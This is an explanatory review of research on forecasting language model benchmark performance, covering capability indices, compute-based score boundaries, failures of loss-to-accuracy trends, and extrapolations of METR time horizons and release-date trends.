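Cai and colleagues also found that mathematical skill depended more on the number of training tokens, while common sense depended more on the number of parameters. Two models from the same family trained with equal compute can therefore have different strengths, which a forecast based only on total compute would miss.

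### A single scale for models and benchmarks

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table, but developers rarely test old models on new benchmarks, or new models on old ones that have become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(M − D)))

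M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above that scores 73% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1 and 95% on one with a steepness of 3. The fit used no information about compute or release dates. It covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

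Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an index value. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, so anyone with a model's index value can estimate its score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. The index has the same limit as the method of Ruan and colleagues, because a new model has no index value until someone has tested it.

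On average, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues calculated these figures from the same scores they used to fit the formula, so they are weak evidence of how well it forecasts. The largest errors came from models with unusual strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

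When nearly all models so far have failed a new benchmark, their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, which would make forecasts for stronger models too low.

Because the fit ignores compute, the researchers could check afterwards how capability depends on it. Within each of three Llama generations, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.46 units in the Llama 2 family but only 0.28 in Llama 3.1. For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. They also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability had been falling about sixfold a year, with estimates ranging from no fall to fiftyfold. If the central figure is right, a curve predicting scores from compute goes out of date within a year or two. Ho and colleagues also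 extrapolated capability by release date, and a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have been slightly too low.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, return to forecasting from compute, but they estimate the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. They use this boundary because models with equal compute in the main training run can have very different scores, as many developers post-train the same base model in different ways. Post-training is the training that follows the main run, for example to make the model follow instructions or reason through problems. The boundary is a rough measure of what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of compute.

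The researchers used results for about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. At 10²⁴ FLOP, their fitted sigmoid puts the boundary at 83% on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA.

To see whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These errors are in the share of models, not in their scores. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute, so a low error on this measure is fairly easy to achieve. They also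 tested only levels of compute that both periods covered. The result therefore supports using the boundary for slightly newer models of familiar sizes, but does not test extrapolation to larger ones.

The boundary on the mathematics benchmark kept rising. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. This fit holds the number of parameters constant but not compute, so part of the rise may come from training small models on more text. Even so, a forecast based on early models would have greatly underestimated how well later small models could do in mathematics.

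Post-training also matters much more on some benchmarks than on others. Base models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Across families, base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less, while the boundary rose much more consistently. Compute therefore predicts the best score developers can get from a base model better than it predicts any particular model's score. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the principal component analysis on their own data, only the first component rose clearly with compute, although the first three captured about 95% of the variation.

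## Where the forecasts failed, and why

Loss falls smoothly as models scale, and a multiple-choice score is calculated from the same probabilities as the loss. The smooth trend must therefore disappear somewhere in the steps that turn those probabilities into a score.

### Wrong answers gain probability too

Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) followed scores on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks step by step, from raw probability to accuracy, in five public model families. For each question, they ranked a family's models and training snapshots by compute and by score, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means more compute always went with a better score.

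One analysis of ARC-Challenge began with the probability a model gives to the text of the right answer, out of everything it could write next. The correlation between this probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Keeping only the listed options and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100% cut that share to 40%. Converting the rescaled probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation with compute further.

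An invented question with four options shows how a better model can lose a point:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the other two, together | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Right answer's share of the listed options | 50% | 40% |
| Result | correct | wrong |

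Suppose the right answer to a question becomes twice as likely, but one wrong answer becomes five times as likely and is now the model's choice. The loss on the right answer has fallen, even though the model answers incorrectly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options usually gain probability together as compute grows, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecast of the loss on right answers doesn't capture that variation.

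Switching to a smoother metric such as the Brier score does not solve the problem, because the Brier score uses the same rescaled probabilities. In the example, it also worsens, from 0.34 to 0.62 if the two weakest options are equally likely. Averaging over many questions may not help much either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the result changes only if one of them was competing with the right answer, so Schaeffer and colleagues see no reason for these shifts to cancel out.

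That argument shows why an average can be hard to predict, but Bhagia and colleagues used their model ladder to forecast MMLU accuracy to within 0.6 points from the loss on right answers alone. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate. Their explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests. It doesn't apply to coding benchmarks, where a program either passes its tests or fails them and there are no listed wrong answers to compete with the right one.

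### Tasks without a regular curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to see how the score on each changed as loss fell. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met that standard.

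Forecasts failed on the other 28 tasks for different reasons. On some, scores fell as the loss improved. On others, scores changed direction partway, scattered too widely around their trend, or showed no trend at all. On the last group, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose quickly.

Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of their curves instead of testing forecasts on held-out models, so the 39% does not measure the share of tasks that can be forecast. They also count a breakthrough as irregular because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate, but most of the methods in the previous two sections fit sigmoids, sometimes with good results. Their count is better used as evidence against assuming that a new benchmark will follow a simple curve.

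A trend can also depend on which validation text, kept separate from the training data, researchers use to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, another public collection. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at HellaSwag, even when their loss was worse. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the same change from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

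Both comparisons used the same models and the same HellaSwag scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. A loss-to-score curve fitted to models trained on one data mix may therefore mislead a developer who plans to change the mix.

Details of the test matter as well. Ten of the 46 tasks also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, which used some of the same training data. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends in the two studies:

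| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | Magnusson and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Clean trend |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Rises | Rises, with a different shape and amount of noise |

Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA, though the studies also differed in model design and task formatting. The BoolQ result is less worrying because Magnusson and colleagues' models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. A forecaster with a wider range of models could have found it.

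Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their models come from only two earlier projects, which may share unknown biases, and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Krajewski and colleagues forecast twelve benchmarks to within about 2 points on average, but they excluded scores near chance and used only one training recipe.

### A predictor with no fixed curve

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster can have a program learn the shapes of accuracy curves from examples. Lourie, Hu, Cho and two co-authors did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, training a small neural network on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 training runs of public models on 66 tasks. The network receives the accuracies from the first 20% of a new training run and predicts the rest. It also receives the probability that the model being trained gave to each of 256,000 pieces of ordinary text, because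 an average loss doesn't show how those probabilities are distributed.

The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted separately to each task. The sigmoid had the advantage of being given the true loss at each later point, which a real forecaster would have to predict, but only the network was given the new run's early scores. About 90% of the improvement remained when the researchers withheld all loss data, so most of it came from learning from accuracy curves.

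These averages include many scores that hardly change. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training examples gave an error of 3.9 points. The sigmoid was barely better, at 3.6, while the network's error was 2.0. The gap between the sigmoid and the network was much larger on HellaSwag, where the sigmoid was off by 4.0 points and the network by 0.5. On BoolQ, both were off by more than 5 points.

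The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it was trained on data from models with at most about 1 billion. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the sigmoid. But it needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it extrapolates over only a fivefold increase in compute. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, which is easier than forecasting a model's scores before training begins. The tests covered only classification tasks, not tasks where a model has to write a program or a long answer.

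### Forecasting the best models by date

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to forecast how well the best agents would do almost a year later. They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two predicted it directly from compute or release date, while the other four first predicted a general measure of capability.

Pimpale and colleagues used a straight line to predict a model's capability measure from date or compute, and then a sigmoid to predict its benchmark score from that measure. One capability measure was the first principal component of the model's benchmark scores. The other was its Elo rating, similar to a chess rating, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

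They tested the routes on 38 existing models, fitting each to earlier models and forecasting the best of the later ones. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute did when the forecast went through a capability measure, and slightly worse when it didn't. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date works because it reflects both growing compute and better training methods. But they had few leading models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest gives little evidence about how well the method works a year ahead.

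The actual forecasts used Arena ratings because nearly all leading models had one. They covered two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench (a test of cybersecurity skills), with separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly reported agents. The simple agent could run commands and Python code and edit files, within a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Best agents reach 90% (95% interval) |
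|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

They also forecast when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is likely to contain the true date, but it is of little use for planning.

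We can partly check the SWE-bench forecast against results from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Aaron Staley put the best score at about 75% in a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Pimpale and colleagues had cited 62% for the best agent known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increase was about half of what the 87% forecast required, and slightly more than half the time had passed. The forecast was therefore on course at best, since gains on a sigmoid slow as it nears its ceiling. However, we can't judge a forecast for January by a score from August, and testing the 54% forecast requires a result from the same simple agent.

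The same comment shows a clearer miss in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, which had forecast 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month.

### Two trends that models outran

Some forecasters avoid the ceiling by extrapolating a measure that has none. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

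Growth in time horizons sped up, but less than some people first expected. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have on METR's tasks at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then led with about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

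The forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In thirteen months, a five-hour horizon grows to about 18 hours if it doubles every 210 days, and to about 38 hours if it doubles every 135. Cotra's median was much closer to the slower rate.

By February, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision, because its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included the old trend's prediction of about 6.4 hours. Results on individual tasks gave her revision more support. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

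Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Starting from five hours, tenfold growth would give about 61 hours by the end of the year, well above Cotra's original median of 24 hours but below her new guess of more than 100. Cotra also warned that METR might struggle to create new, similar tasks that could measure horizons through the end of the year.

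*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of systematic error changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than any single horizon.

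However, equal growth in time horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This flat stretch could make progress look faster while models were passing through it, but it cannot explain the growth from five hours onwards.

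Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above both the previous record of 169 and the trend among recent reasoning models. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues caution that a single data point is not enough to say that the trend has become steeper.

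### Why trends by date break

Forecasts by date assume that progress will continue at its past pace. That assumption failed in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to earlier models. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering.

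Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived. It adds that the acceleration may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can train models more easily when a program can verify the answers. Trends in programming and mathematics scores may therefore predict scores on other benchmarks poorly.

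It is also hard to know how long such a change will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a large share of developers' compute.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as a new model does. In Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent known to use the same model solved 62%. That 29-point gap is larger than the 25-point rise, from 62% to 87%, that they forecast for the best agents by January 2026. A plot of published scores by date therefore reflects improvements in both agents and models, and it may not be possible to separate the two.

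Benchmarks also become less informative once models solve nearly every task, because better models have little room to score higher and small differences in results produce a very wide range of ability estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original time-horizon tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. The first principal component has the same weakness once models reach the top of every benchmark in it. Arena ratings have no ceiling, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison, so a rating forecast for next year may not represent the same ability as that rating does today.

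Even a correct benchmark forecast can mislead readers about how well a model does practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks were messier than METR's, so the gap does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.
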